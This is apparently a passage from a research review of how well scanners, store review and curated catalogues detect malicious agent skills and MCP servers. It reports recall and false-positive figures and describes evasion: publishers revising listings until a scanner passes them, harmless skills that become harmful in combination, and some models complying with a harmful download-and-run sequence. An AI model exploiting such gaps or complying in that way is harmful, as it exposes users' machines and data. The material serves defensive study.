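Used alone, most of these tools either flagged nearly every skill or missed nearly every malicious one. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,587 benign ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 12.9% of the malicious skills and flagged six benign ones. One injection detector flagged all 7,944 skills.

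Pairing the tools reduced one kind of error but increased the other. When an alarm from either tool was enough, OSSGadget and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails together caught 99.2% of the malicious skills but also flagged 96.4% of the benign ones. When both tools had to agree, the pairs with the fewest false alarms caught 5% or less of the malicious skills. Adding a pair to Sentry or AI-Infra-Guard and requiring all three tools to agree cut the false positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%.

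Guo and colleagues conclude that a skill is often malicious because of the relationship between its code and its instructions, which neither kind of tool examines. This is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it because several of the tools barely distinguished malicious skills from benign ones. DataSentinel, for example, flagged 99.7% of the malicious skills and 99.5% of the benign ones, so combining its results with those of other tools adds almost no information.

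Checking the evidence behind each alarm works better than accepting every alarm. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, tested a scanner that uses both rules and a model. When a finding from either was enough to flag a skill, recall was 96.5% and the false positive rate was 33.5%. After a second model checked each finding against the lines it cited, the false positive rate fell to 4.6%, while recall was 96.0%. The rules contributed little, since the first model's findings alone did almost as well after the same check.

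Records of what a skill does when it runs can also help scanners. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of model-based agents on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. Given only the contents of each skill, the agents caught 68% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 benign ones. With records from a sandbox run, they caught 79% and wrongly flagged five. Adding matches from static rules raised the share caught to 85%, with still five false alarms.

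### What the rates imply for a whole registry

Half of MalSkillBench is malicious, so its precision figures do not carry over to a registry. Koc and colleagues recorded 206 malicious verdicts among 67,453 skills on ClawHub, or 0.3%. Suppose that those 206 skills are malicious, that the other 67,247 are benign, and that each scanner keeps the recall and false positive rate it had on MalSkillBench. Sentry would then flag

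0.984 × 206 ≈ 203 malicious skills and (937 / 4,000) × 67,247 ≈ 15,750 benign ones.

Its precision would be 203 / (203 + 15,750), or about 1.3%. The same calculation for three other scanners gives:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 203 | 3 | 15,750 | 1.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 178 | 28 | 10,420 | 1.7% |
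| Snyk Agent Scan | 59 | 147 | 1,380 | 4.1% |
| VirusTotal | 44 | 162 | 67 | 40% |

Blocking every skill Sentry flags would remove almost a quarter of the registry. Sentry could still serve as a first filter, because the 51,500 skills it passes would include only three malicious ones. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, its false positive rate would have to fall from 23.4% to about 0.3%. The scanner of Gandhi and colleagues comes closer, with 91.0% recall and a 1.2% false positive rate on 1,000 MalSkillBench skills. In this registry, it would still raise about 810 false alarms, and only 19% of its alarms would be correct.

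Each assumption could be wrong. A language model produced nearly all the verdicts behind the 206, and people have not confirmed them. If 1% of the skills were malicious, Sentry's precision would be about 4%. The false positive rates come from ClawHub's most downloaded skills, and the rates may be higher or lower for obscure skills.

VirusTotal's 40% is especially uncertain because it is based on four false positives. On the same 67,453 skills, VirusTotal actually flagged 5,225, including 150 of the 206, which gives a precision of 2.9% if every other skill was benign. Koc and colleagues counted "suspicious" verdicts as flags, which may explain part of the gap. The screening of the benign test skills may explain more.

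Other test collections also contain a far higher share of malicious skills than a registry does. *SkillGate* (2026) uses one of the more realistic mixtures, with 150 malicious skills in 1,650, but that is still about 30 times the share in this example.

### One scanner, eight scores

Later tests give very different results for the same scanner. These are the scores for Cisco's skill-scanner without a language model:

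| Who tested it | Test skills | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Ou and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 25.7% | 12.0% |
| Li and colleagues | MalSkillBench | 44.7% | 13.1% |
| Ou and colleagues | SkillTrustBench | 71.3% | 13.8% |
| Li and colleagues | SkillTrustBench | 79.1% | 30.5% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 140 skills from three sources | 91% | 55% |
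| Ou and colleagues | 157 real malicious skills, 299 benign | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,384 skills from three sources | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The table adds two sources to those already discussed: *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues developed SkillSentry.

The results differ partly because the testers turned findings into verdicts in different ways. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised a single alert. Wang and colleagues counted only findings of high or critical severity. They also gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction text, so it could not find anything in separate scripts. The three teams that used MalSkillBench probably also ran different versions of the scanner.

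A scanner's score also depends on which attacks are in the collection. Nearly all the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench, Tencent's collection, run or deliver code, which suits a rule-based scanner. Of the 157 real skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 85 came from one publisher, so a rule set that misses that publisher's template misses over half the collection. The template doesn't fully explain the low score of Cisco's scanner, which caught about 11 of the 157. Even if the scanner missed all 85 copies, it caught only about 15% of the other 72.

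Scanners that use a model did better on those real skills. AI-Infra-Guard caught 87.3% of the malicious ones and flagged 16.7% of the benign ones. But SkillSpector with a small model caught 20.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 20.7% of the benign ones, which is no better than flagging skills at random.

Replacing a scanner's model can change its results more than replacing its rules. Skill Vetter is a skill that has an agent inspect other skills. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of MalSkillBench's benign skills when Li and colleagues ran it in OpenClaw, but 51.1% when Ou and colleagues ran it with a small model on their own hardware. The rate also depends on the skills tested, rising to 49.5% on SkillTrustBench in Li and colleagues' setup. A buyer therefore needs to know which model and which skills were used to measure a scanner's accuracy.

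### What Tencent reports about its own scanner

Tencent Zhuque Lab says it created SkillTrustBench partly because of this dependence on the model. The full collection has 2,863 malicious, 1,014 suspicious and 1,643 normal skills. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which introduces the benchmark, says the team chose them from 62,652 marketplace skills.

Tencent also makes AI-Infra-Guard, and it ranks models by running that scanner with each of them on 556 of the cases. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, the scanner did best with DeepSeek v4 Flash, with a recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 6.6%. Ou and colleagues ran the same scanner with their small model and got a recall of 90.2% and a false positive rate of 23.7%. They used the full collection except for the suspicious skills, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is consistent with Tencent's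 point about models.

The low false positive rate of 6.6% is less certain than it looks, because the subset contains only 166 normal skills, of which the scanner flagged 11.

On the same 556 cases, Gandhi and colleagues found a different weakness in two other scanners, SkillSieve and AgentSkillsScanner. A static filter had labelled more than 97% of the skills these scanners missed as safe, so those skills never reached a model. SkillSieve flagged 0.6% of the normal skills but caught only 55.4% of the others.

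### MCP servers

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 generated malicious MCP servers, ten in each of 12 attack categories. The scanner mcp-scan detected four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard also had limited success.

The result for mcp-scan partly reflects its narrow purpose, since many of the servers had malicious content in launch commands, startup code or other parts outside its scope. The servers also varied little for their number, because a generator assembled them from a small set of components that included five malicious launch commands and ten malicious tools. A scanner that missed one component would therefore miss it in every server that used it. Both scanners may have changed since September 2025.

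A newer comparison, *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), tests how well analysers find vulnerabilities in 100 real MCP servers sampled from 10,121. This is a different task from recognising a server built to do harm.

### Whether generated attacks resemble real ones

The generated skills in MalSkillBench have a basis in real attacks, because attackers do move old malware into skills. Guo and colleagues show this with the fake calculator described earlier, whose script does the same thing as code in a malicious PyPI package, with little changed except the server's address. Generation also supplies attacks that are scarce in public reports, either because attackers seldom use them or because nobody notices them.

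However, the mixture is artificial, because Guo and colleagues aimed for similar numbers in each of the 108 combinations, whereas 86% of the real skills used a fake prerequisite. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the generated code attacks but only 74.0% of the real skills, most of which were also code attacks. They suggest that the real skills gave AI-Infra-Guard's model too little information, since many consisted of a short description and the name of a fake package.

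The choice of model may also have raised some scores. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether instruction attacks had worked, and it also powered two of the tested scanners, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's. Attacks whose effects it failed to recognise were less likely to enter the collection, and those two scanners might also have been more likely to miss them.

Wang and colleagues looked for other shortcuts. They combined MalSkillBench, SkillTrustBench and other public sources into 9,740 distinct skills and trained a simple program that counts words and pairs of words. It cannot follow data through a script or compare an action with a skill's purpose. Yet when the test skills came from the same sources as the training skills, it wrongly flagged only 9.4% of the benign ones and scored 0.932 out of 1 on a measure that averages performance on both classes. On three sources left out of training, it still caught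 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 340 of 545 benign ones. It had apparently learned to recognize benign skills from particular collections, which is of little use for a new registry.

In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the same collection, and it made similar mistakes. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of benign skills from familiar sources and 36.0% of those from unfamiliar ones. One unfamiliar source consisted of generated pairs that were identical except for a command, which reported disk space in the benign version and deleted files in the malicious one. The small model flagged all 90 benign versions and all 90 malicious ones. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, flagged none of the benign versions. But across the three unfamiliar sources, it caught only 42.8% of the malicious skills, compared with 97.3% for the small model.

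Wang and colleagues also found duplicates among MalSkillBench's 3,944 malicious skills. Removing exact copies and copies that differed only in formatting left 3,430. They excluded the benchmark's 4,000 benign skills from their main collection because they do not consider a skill benign just because a marketplace has not flagged it. If 0.3% of those skills were malicious, about 12 would be mislabeled. Correcting those labels would barely change Sentry's count of 937 false positives, but VirusTotal had only four, and some or all of them could turn out to be correct detections.

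## Human review and curated pools

Someone has to decide which scanner alarms to act on, and many of those decisions depend on facts that aren't in the scanned files.

A reviewer can ask whether a skill's access fits its purpose. Summarising a CSV file, for instance, doesn't require uploading it. A reviewer can also check who the publisher is. For postmark-mcp, one email to Postmark might have been enough. Reviewers can also judge whether a publisher has disclosed enough. The financial adviser skill that Unit 42 found on ClawHub earned its publisher a commission, and a reviewer might accept such a skill only if the publisher told users about the commission before they installed it.

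Software can now try to judge whether a skill's behaviour fits its purpose. *SkillPrivus* (2026) presents a scanner that compares how a skill handles data with what the skill is supposed to do. The scanner flagged potential violations in 54.5% of 563 skills, including some that had already passed security scans. Its judgements matched those of human annotators almost as well as the annotators matched one another. That is a modest standard, because people often disagree about such cases. The two researchers who reviewed 359 flagged skills for Etteib and colleagues could not agree on 121 of them. People still have a clearer advantage in checking identity, because they can contact a company or ask a publisher to explain an odd request.

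### Voice apps on Alexa and Google Assistant

The most thorough test of store review predates today's AI agents. For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted rule-breaking voice apps to Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant between April 2019 and July 2020. Both platforms certify apps before publishing them. Each app broke one of 55 content or privacy rules, for example by carrying advertisements or asking children for their names. If an app was approved, the researchers then removed the offending content.

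| Store and category | Submitted | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 | 100% |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 | 100% |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 | 52% |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 | 24% |

These rates include apps that passed only after the researchers had revised and resubmitted them. Amazon approved 193 of the 234 Alexa apps (82%) on first submission. It rejected the other 41 at least once, mostly over privacy policies. Google never approved 233 of the 381 apps submitted to it, even after revisions, and was stricter with children's apps.

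Amazon's decisions were also inconsistent. It rejected one app twice for different reasons, then approved it with the same offending content. It also approved 20 apps that one account had submitted within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule. Cheng and colleagues concluded that testers tried only a few exchanges with each app and Amazon relied heavily on a form in which developers described their own apps. Some test apps even announced that they contained policy-violating content. The researchers could not tell whether people or software made the decisions, so the rates describe the certification process as a whole, not human reviewers' judgement.

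Neither company could read an app's main code, which ran on a server the developer controlled. As with a remote MCP server, the developer could change the code after approval. The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021) describes a later study of 90,194 Alexa apps that confirmed this was possible. The study also found that a publisher could use any developer name, so certification did not establish who had made an app.

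A high approval rate for test apps does not mean a store is full of bad ones, because most developers don't set out to break the rules. Cheng and colleagues tried 755 children's apps on Alexa, chosen because they had a privacy policy or low ratings, and found violations in 31. They found violations in one of Google's 114 children's apps. According to *Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon*, Amazon also checks apps after publication, so some violations may not last long.

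There is also weak evidence that certification catches simple faults. *SkillScanner* (2023) found 14 Alexa apps whose source code lacked a valid privacy policy or had an invalid name, while the published versions had neither fault. Amazon may have rejected the apps until the developers fixed them. But a checklist is enough to find such faults, so catching them shows little about how well reviewers recognise deception.

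### Extension stores and agent directories

Browser extension stores face a problem closer to that of tool pools, because they receive the code itself. Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues reported in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (2015) that Google's system detected 96.5% of malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store. Over three years it caught 9,523, nearly a tenth of all submissions, and Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. All of the researchers worked for Google, and the detection rate excludes any malware that nobody recognised.

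An outside study, *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), was less favourable. It found that 86% of rule-breaking extensions closely resembled ones the Chrome store had already vetted, and that removal took months or years. But the store's own review also caught much that antivirus software missed, since antivirus engines detected only 1% of the malware the store had flagged.

Several teams have since submitted their own test items. A University of Wisconsin–Madison team tested Chrome's store, as Dark Reading reported in *Google's Souped-up Chrome Store Review Process Foiled by Data-Stealer* (2023). Singh, Varshney and colleagues tested both Chrome's and Firefox's stores in *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025). For agent tools, *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) tested three MCP directories, and OX Security tested eleven in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026). Li, Chen and colleagues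 submitted skills to Tencent's SkillHub, which reviews them before publication, in *A Finger on the Scale* (2026).

| Pool | Submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome Web Store, 2023 | One extension able to steal data | Approved |
| Firefox add-on store, 2025 | Nine types of malicious extension | Nine reported as published |
| Chrome Web Store, 2025 | The same nine types | One reported as published |
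| Three MCP directories, 2025 | One server openly labelled as malicious | All three accepted it |
| Eleven MCP registries, 2026 | A trial malicious server | Nine accepted it |
| Tencent SkillHub, 2026 | Two openly harmful skills, two with an undisclosed bias | Blocked the harmful two, published the biased two |

The Firefox result is uncertain because Singh and colleagues describe publishing only two specific extensions there. Their table may include types that they merely expected to pass.

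The MCP results are stronger evidence of missing review than of poor reviewers. The documentation for the server in *Beyond the Protocol* stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour, and anyone who opened the page could have read this. Glama, one of the directories, still labelled the server "safe to use". The suspicious function did nothing harmful, so a scanner that looked only for harmful operations could reasonably have passed it.

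OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission in the larger test. It doesn't explain why GitHub did so or what happened at the eleventh registry. A reviewer may have recognised the server as malicious, or the registry may not accept unknown publishers. Either would have protected users, but only the first would show that review can tell good submissions from bad ones.

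SkillHub's results are most relevant to disclosure. The two biased skills did their advertised job while favouring a choice that served someone other than the user, and both passed review. Four skills are too few to estimate a rate, but the outcome resembles that of the undisclosed commissions on ClawHub. Reviewers who look for harm to the computer can miss skills that work against the user's interests.

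*Beyond the Protocol* also tested how well people recognise malicious servers. Twenty participants, mostly developers, researchers and students, chose from 13 MCP servers to build a travel-planning agent, and 15 of them picked at least one of the four malicious ones. The researchers then told them that four of the servers were malicious. One participant found all four, and eight found none.

On average, participants found 1.15 of the four. Picking four of the 13 servers at random would find about 1.23 on average, although participants may have named fewer than four each. The six who worked in security did better, finding an average of 2.2, compared with 0.7 for everyone else. Most ordinary users therefore can't usefully follow the advice to read a tool's code before installing it.

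### Reading 140 listings in full

Pandey and colleagues built a scanner that rated 5,971 of 6,309 skills benign. To check these ratings, they had human reviewers read every file in 140 of the 5,971, chosen at random. The reviewers found no threats that the scanner had missed.

A sample without a miss can still come from a population that contains some. If *m* is the share of benign-rated listings that are really threats, the chance of drawing 140 without finding one is (1 − *m*)¹⁴⁰. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

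(1 − *m*)¹⁴⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/140) ≈ 2.1%.

With any higher miss rate, more than 95% of such samples would have contained at least one missed threat.

This bound is loose for something as rare as malware. It allows for about 126 missed threats among the 5,971 listings, while the scanner flagged 338. Even if every flag were correct, recall could be as low as 338 / (338 + 126), or 73%. In the large crawls, people confirmed at most 0.3% of skills as malicious. If the scanner missed threats at that rate, a sample of 140 would still contain none about two-thirds of the time.

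The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognised every threat in the skills they read. If they recognised only half, roughly the rate of the six security workers in the MCP study, the bound would double to about 4.2%. The reviewers worked without seeing each other's conclusions and recorded the lines that decided each verdict. A lead reviewer rechecked every claimed miss and borderline case, and rejected two plausible claims. In one, what looked like a device fingerprint was a random identifier that the skill generated locally. The paper describes no such recheck of skills that a reviewer considered plainly harmless, so a skill with an overlooked threat could have been counted as benign.

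The reading gives no information about false alarms. Pandey and colleagues do not report precision because they had begun but not finished a separate review, which included 91 flagged skills from one marketplace.

### The hours that review takes

ClawHub had 25,504 skills with a "suspicious" verdict at the end of May 2026. If a reviewer needed 20 minutes for each, reading all of them once would take

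25,504 × 20 / 60 ≈ 8,500 hours,

or about five people working full time for a year. The 20 minutes is an assumption. At five minutes per skill, the total would be about 2,100 hours, but a folder full of scripts could easily take an hour. Having two people read each skill independently, as several of the research teams did, would double the total.

New listings add to the backlog. ClawHub grew by roughly 10,600 listings a month between March and June. If 38% of those also received a suspicious verdict, reading them would take about another 1,300 hours each month, not counting updates to existing skills.

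An operator can reduce the work by choosing which listings people review. Reviewing the 206 skills with a "malicious" verdict would take less than 70 hours and would protect honest publishers from being wrongly blocked. Checking for threats the scanner missed would take longer. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand of the listings the scanner passed is a threat, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 of them and find no threats, which would take 1,000 hours.

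Pandey and colleagues also save labour by applying most increases in a skill's severity automatically. A person reviews every reduction before it takes effect. Reviewers can therefore focus on the decisions that could hide a real threat, but some harmless skills stay flagged for longer.

### Docker's MCP Catalog

A curated pool admits fewer listings, so reviewers have less to check. Docker, whose software packages programs into isolated containers, builds many of the servers in its MCP Catalog itself. In December, Docker (2025) explained that it pins each server it builds to an exact commit and that its build system rejects any entry without a pin. Users therefore get a program built from source code that Docker's reviewers could inspect.

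Every night, an automated process checks the servers' repositories for newer commits and proposes an update for each one. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, then examine the changes and write a report with a risk rating. A critical finding blocks the update, while high and medium findings produce warnings. Docker's staff read the reports and make the final decision. Reviewing changes this way could have exposed the change to postmark-mcp.

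Because the code under review could contain prompt injections, Docker runs the reviewing agents in containers without direct internet access or secret keys, and they cannot alter the code. These restrictions limit the damage a misled agent could do, but the agent could still write an incorrect report. Docker plans to approve most updates automatically once it has tuned the criteria, and a misleading report could then lead to approval without human review.

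By December 2025, Docker's reviews had found programming errors with security implications but nothing malicious. This is weak evidence of safety, since Docker doesn't say how many servers or updates it examined, and attackers may prefer pools that are easier to enter. The catalogue marks each server as coming from a "known publisher" or the community, and Docker reviews the code of both.

### The directories of Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI

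Anthropic's Connectors Directory lists MCP servers for use in its Claude products, with two levels of review. Community connectors pass Anthropic's automated checks without an in-depth review, while Anthropic examines Verified connectors for security, reliability and compatibility. Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit". It means that a connector's tools worked and that the connector met the directory's policy "at the time of review".

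The label affects how prominently the directory displays a connector and gives Verified connectors some extra features in the Claude interface. It does not limit access, so once a user has connected a Community connector, its tools can reach as much as those of any other. Claude can also suggest any connector in the directory when it seems relevant to a conversation, so admission to the directory affects even users who never browse it.

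Much of the checklist for authors concerns tool quality, such as how a server splits, names and describes its tools. Good descriptions also help somewhat with safety, since agents use them to choose tools. According to the Anthropic Software Directory Policy, which covers skills and plugins as well as servers, Anthropic reviews listings on submission and later. None of these documents includes figures for how many submissions Anthropic rejects or how many harmful ones it has missed.

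GitHub's MCP Registry prioritises authority and standardisation over the number of entries, according to a comparison of directories by the login-software company Descope. The registry's rejection of OX Security's trial server is consistent with that description, but a single rejection is weak evidence.

An official store's rules protect users only as far as its operator enforces them. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several customised chatbots in OpenAI's store that were presented as a "girlfriend", although OpenAI's policy banned chatbots made for romantic companionship. A simple search of names and tags could have caught them.

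### Company allowlists

A company can restrict its agents to tools it has approved. *When MCP Servers Attack* proposes that the application running the agent keep a list of verified servers and another of known malicious ones. The list of malicious servers can stop only those already identified, whereas the approved list also blocks unknown servers, including harmless ones that have not yet been reviewed.

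The protection the list gives depends on what it names. OX Security advises companies to approve specific registries and block all others. This is easy to maintain, but it lets in every listing that an approved registry accepts. A list of exact versions is much stricter, but someone has to update it whenever a tool changes. Companies need to enforce either kind of list on the machines where agents run, because their software inventories often omit MCP servers.

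A company's own reviewers can also judge whether a skill's actions are acceptable under company rules, which a public registry cannot do. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) identified 705 skills that scanners had passed but whose instructions call for actions an organisation might forbid. One publisher accounts for 506 of them, and 134 others account for the remaining 199. A skill that changes a live database could be routine at one company and unacceptable at another, so each company has to decide whether to permit it, even if the registry lists it as clean.

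### Coverage, delay and gatekeeping

Curation protects users only when they install tools from the curated pool. Open directories such as skills.sh list far more skills than any operator could read, so a curated catalogue will lack many tools that people want. Someone who can't find a tool there may install it from an open registry or copy it from GitHub, with less protection. A small catalogue works best for common tasks, where one reviewed tool can serve many users.

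Review also takes time, which delays urgent fixes. Alexa developers waited several days for a decision, according to *SkillScanner*, and Anthropic says its review times vary with the length of the queue. Docker's nightly checks shorten the wait before an update enters review, but not the review itself. An operator could let security fixes skip the queue, but attackers would then have a reason to describe their updates as security fixes.

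The operator of a curated pool also decides which publishers can reach its users, and some of those publishers may compete with it. Anthropic says it charges no fee, gives nobody a faster review and requires no negotiated agreement. Those commitments limit favouritism in the procedure, but Anthropic still writes and interprets the admission policy. Labels for known publishers also favour established companies over new developers whose code may be just as safe. A company that needs a tool from an unknown developer can review one exact version and add it to its own allowlist, if it has someone able to review the code.

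## What no check before installation can settle

A better scanner or a more careful reviewer would make fewer of the mistakes described so far, but some questions would remain open, either because no procedure can always answer them or because the answer isn't in the files.

### Why no scanner can be right about every program

The basic argument is much older than AI agents. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, imagined a program that runs a virus detector on itself and spreads only if the result is "not a virus". Either result is then wrong. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion in four steps:

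1. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops.
2. Take any program P and redirect its file changes to temporary copies. The altered program can't infect a permanent file, but it stops exactly when P would.
3. Add an instruction that infects a file once the altered program has finished. The combined program is a virus only if P stops.
4. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible.

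Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, meaning any whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One such question is whether a script will ever send a file to an outside server. The theorem does not cover whether a script contains a certain word, because that is a question about its text rather than its behaviour.

The theorem rules out a scanner that always finishes and is never wrong, but it doesn't establish how often a scanner must be wrong. It also doesn't explain the errors in the scanner tests, many of which had ordinary causes such as a missing rule or text that the model never received. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so a scanner could in principle check every state, but even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states.

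The best reply is that a pool doesn't have to accept every program. Linux does this with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of the operating system. As eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains, a checker follows the possible paths through each program and tracks the range of values each variable could hold. It rejects the program unless it can establish that the program follows certain rules, such as always finishing. Before Linux 5.3, it rejected any program with a loop, even if the loop was harmless.

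A skill registry could similarly refuse scripts that assemble commands while running. ClawHub's ban on compiled Python files is a small step in that direction. Honest authors would lose some useful features, and the registry would need rules precise enough for software to check, such as "always finishes". "Malicious" is too imprecise for such a rule, and a skill's English instructions have no fixed meaning for software to check.

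### When the same files deserve different verdicts

A skill might tell the agent to download packages from a particular server. This may be the required procedure at the company that runs the server, but at another company it could let a stranger choose what software goes onto the machines. A scanner that checks only the files has to treat both cases alike, so its verdict will be wrong for one of the companies. A more capable scanner would have the same problem, because the files don't show whom each company trusts.

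Cohen pointed out that viruses use services that are legitimate in other programs. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* gives a current example. Anthropic's skills for Office documents include a script that changes how another program loads its code, apparently to work around a restriction in some sandboxes. The same script would reasonably raise suspicion if it came from an unknown publisher.

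One reply is to give the check the missing context. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) proposes running a skill in its intended setting and judging it by the recorded tool calls and file access. A company can do this with its own servers and rules. A public registry can't reproduce every user's circumstances, but it could publish a conditional verdict, such as "acceptable only if the user's company controls the named server." Someone at the company would still have to check that condition.

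### Harmless skills that become harmful together

A skill's instructions have no effect until a model reads them, and different models respond to them differently. An agent can also carry information from one skill to another. Scanning a single skill therefore can't establish what an agent will do with all the skills it has installed.

*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit system that looks for dangerous combinations of skills. The system first checks each skill for malicious patterns and compares the skill's documentation with its code. It then tags the risky material each skill can pass on and the sensitive operations that could receive such material. Nine rules connect the two kinds of tag. For instance, if one skill outputs credentials and another sends its input to an outside network, the pair could leak those credentials. Tagging each skill once avoids testing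 every combination.

In a March 2026 audit of the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, SkillProbe fully approved 9.9%, approved another 59.8% with minor findings, and marked 30.4% as conditional because of potential risks. It found 499 skills with at least one risky link, which the SkillProbe paper presents as a single connected network with 75,373 links.

That network is weak evidence of 75,373 possible attacks. Its links join any two skills that share a type of risk, whether or not one skill's output could reach the other. A group of 239 skills with the same risk type automatically has 239 × 238 / 2 = 28,441 links, which is the number reported for "fact poisoning", or planting false information in an agent's stored state. The audit also inferred the risks from tags without running the combinations. Its verdicts depended on the model too. On the same 20 skills, the share approved ranged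 from 55% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 95% with two other models.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had people check a similar count in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 ClawHub skills, 651 matched none of these combinations on their own. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of the pairs matched at least one combination when the researchers pooled the two skills' capabilities.

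A pair could match several combinations, so there were 78,878 matches in all. A human reviewer, helped by two models' assessments, checked 200 of them. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all matches, or about 14,400, were real risks. The other 869 skills had each matched a forbidden combination on their own, so an agent can also acquire these capabilities from a single skill.

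The researchers also asked agents to download and run a file as part of a harmful sequence. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the download in all 39 trials with a direct request and tried to run the file in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the team changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest with none installed (17 of 18 trials). The choice of model mattered more than the combination of skills in this test, probably because the agent already had the tools it needed.

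Combinations of skills can change an agent's behaviour even when nobody asks for anything harmful. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) built sandboxed cases in which one skill's output influenced how the agent used another. They counted a success only if the simulated environment changed.

In one set of cases, one skill found a target and another could act on it. Harmful outcomes reached 33.6%, compared with almost none when the agent used either skill alone. In another set, a favourable security assessment from one skill led agents to accept a risky action in more than 96.5% of trials with four of the five models. In a third, advice that the agent could mistake for permission raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. The researchers designed the cases to test these mechanisms, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users face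 such combinations.

A registry can't test every combination of skills, since the 85,130 that Yang and colleagues crawled form about 3.6 billion pairs. But an agent with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, and its software could check them whenever the user adds a skill. Wang and colleagues built a checker that does this in less than a millisecond per installation. The checker covers only their ten forbidden combinations and can't predict how a different model will respond.

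### A publisher who tests first

Scanner tests usually measure recall on attacks that were not designed to evade the scanner being tested. A malicious publisher may be able to run the same scanner privately, revise the listing after each alarm until one version passes, and submit only that version.

Suppose each revision had an independent 1.6% chance of passing, which is the miss rate implied by Sentry's 98.4% recall on MalSkillBench. With 100 revisions, the chance that at least one would pass is

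1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 80%.

In practice, successive revisions of a malicious tool are not independent. A scanner that recognises the core of the attack might catch all of them, but a publisher who learns from each result could succeed much sooner than if the revisions were independent. In June 2026, Trail of Bits reported that overtly malicious skills had passed the scanners of major marketplaces, including ClawHub and skills.sh.

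A registry can make this kind of testing harder by limiting submissions, keeping part of its checking private, or changing its checks often. Cohen suggested a detection threshold that adapts so that attackers can't easily determine it. But secrecy makes things harder for honest publishers, who need to know why a scanner flagged their work, and for outside researchers, who need access to measure its errors. Attackers can also still learn something about a secret scanner each time it accepts or rejects a submission.

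Rescanning existing listings with newer tools is more promising, because a publisher can't test against a scanner that doesn't exist yet.

### What a formal proof covers

Some researchers try to replace a scanner's judgement with a mathematical guarantee. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, which checks whether a skill can exceed the permissions it declares. It recognises eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the command shell, with four levels of access: none, read, write and admin.

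SkillFortify first infers the access a skill needs. A web address implies at least read access to the network, for example, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. Let *I*(*r*) be the inferred access to resource *r*, *D*(*r*) the declared access, and *a* the access a skill actually uses when it runs. The argument is

*a* ≤ *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*).

The first inequality holds if the analysis never underestimates what the skill can do. SkillFortify checks the second for each resource. If both hold, the skill can't exceed its declared permissions.

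SkillFortify examines the commands, addresses and code it can extract from a skill's files, so its proof depends on finding every relevant operation. A command that a script assembles while running is, in Bhardwaj's words, "outside the theorem, not a counterexample to it". The proof also doesn't cover how a model interprets the written instructions. A malicious skill can satisfy the proof by openly declaring broad access. Bhardwaj leaves interactions between skills to future work.

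A separate theorem about confining the skill while it runs assumes a sandbox that checks every action and gives the skill no other source of authority. SkillFortify doesn't include such a sandbox, so the theorem describes what a future one would have to guarantee.

Bhardwaj also tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms. Twelve of the 20 misses involved deceptive or conflicting names, which SkillFortify can't recognise without a list of legitimate ones. Its check for a combination of encoded data and network access found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. The test measures pattern detection on artificial examples, and it neither confirms nor refutes the theorem.

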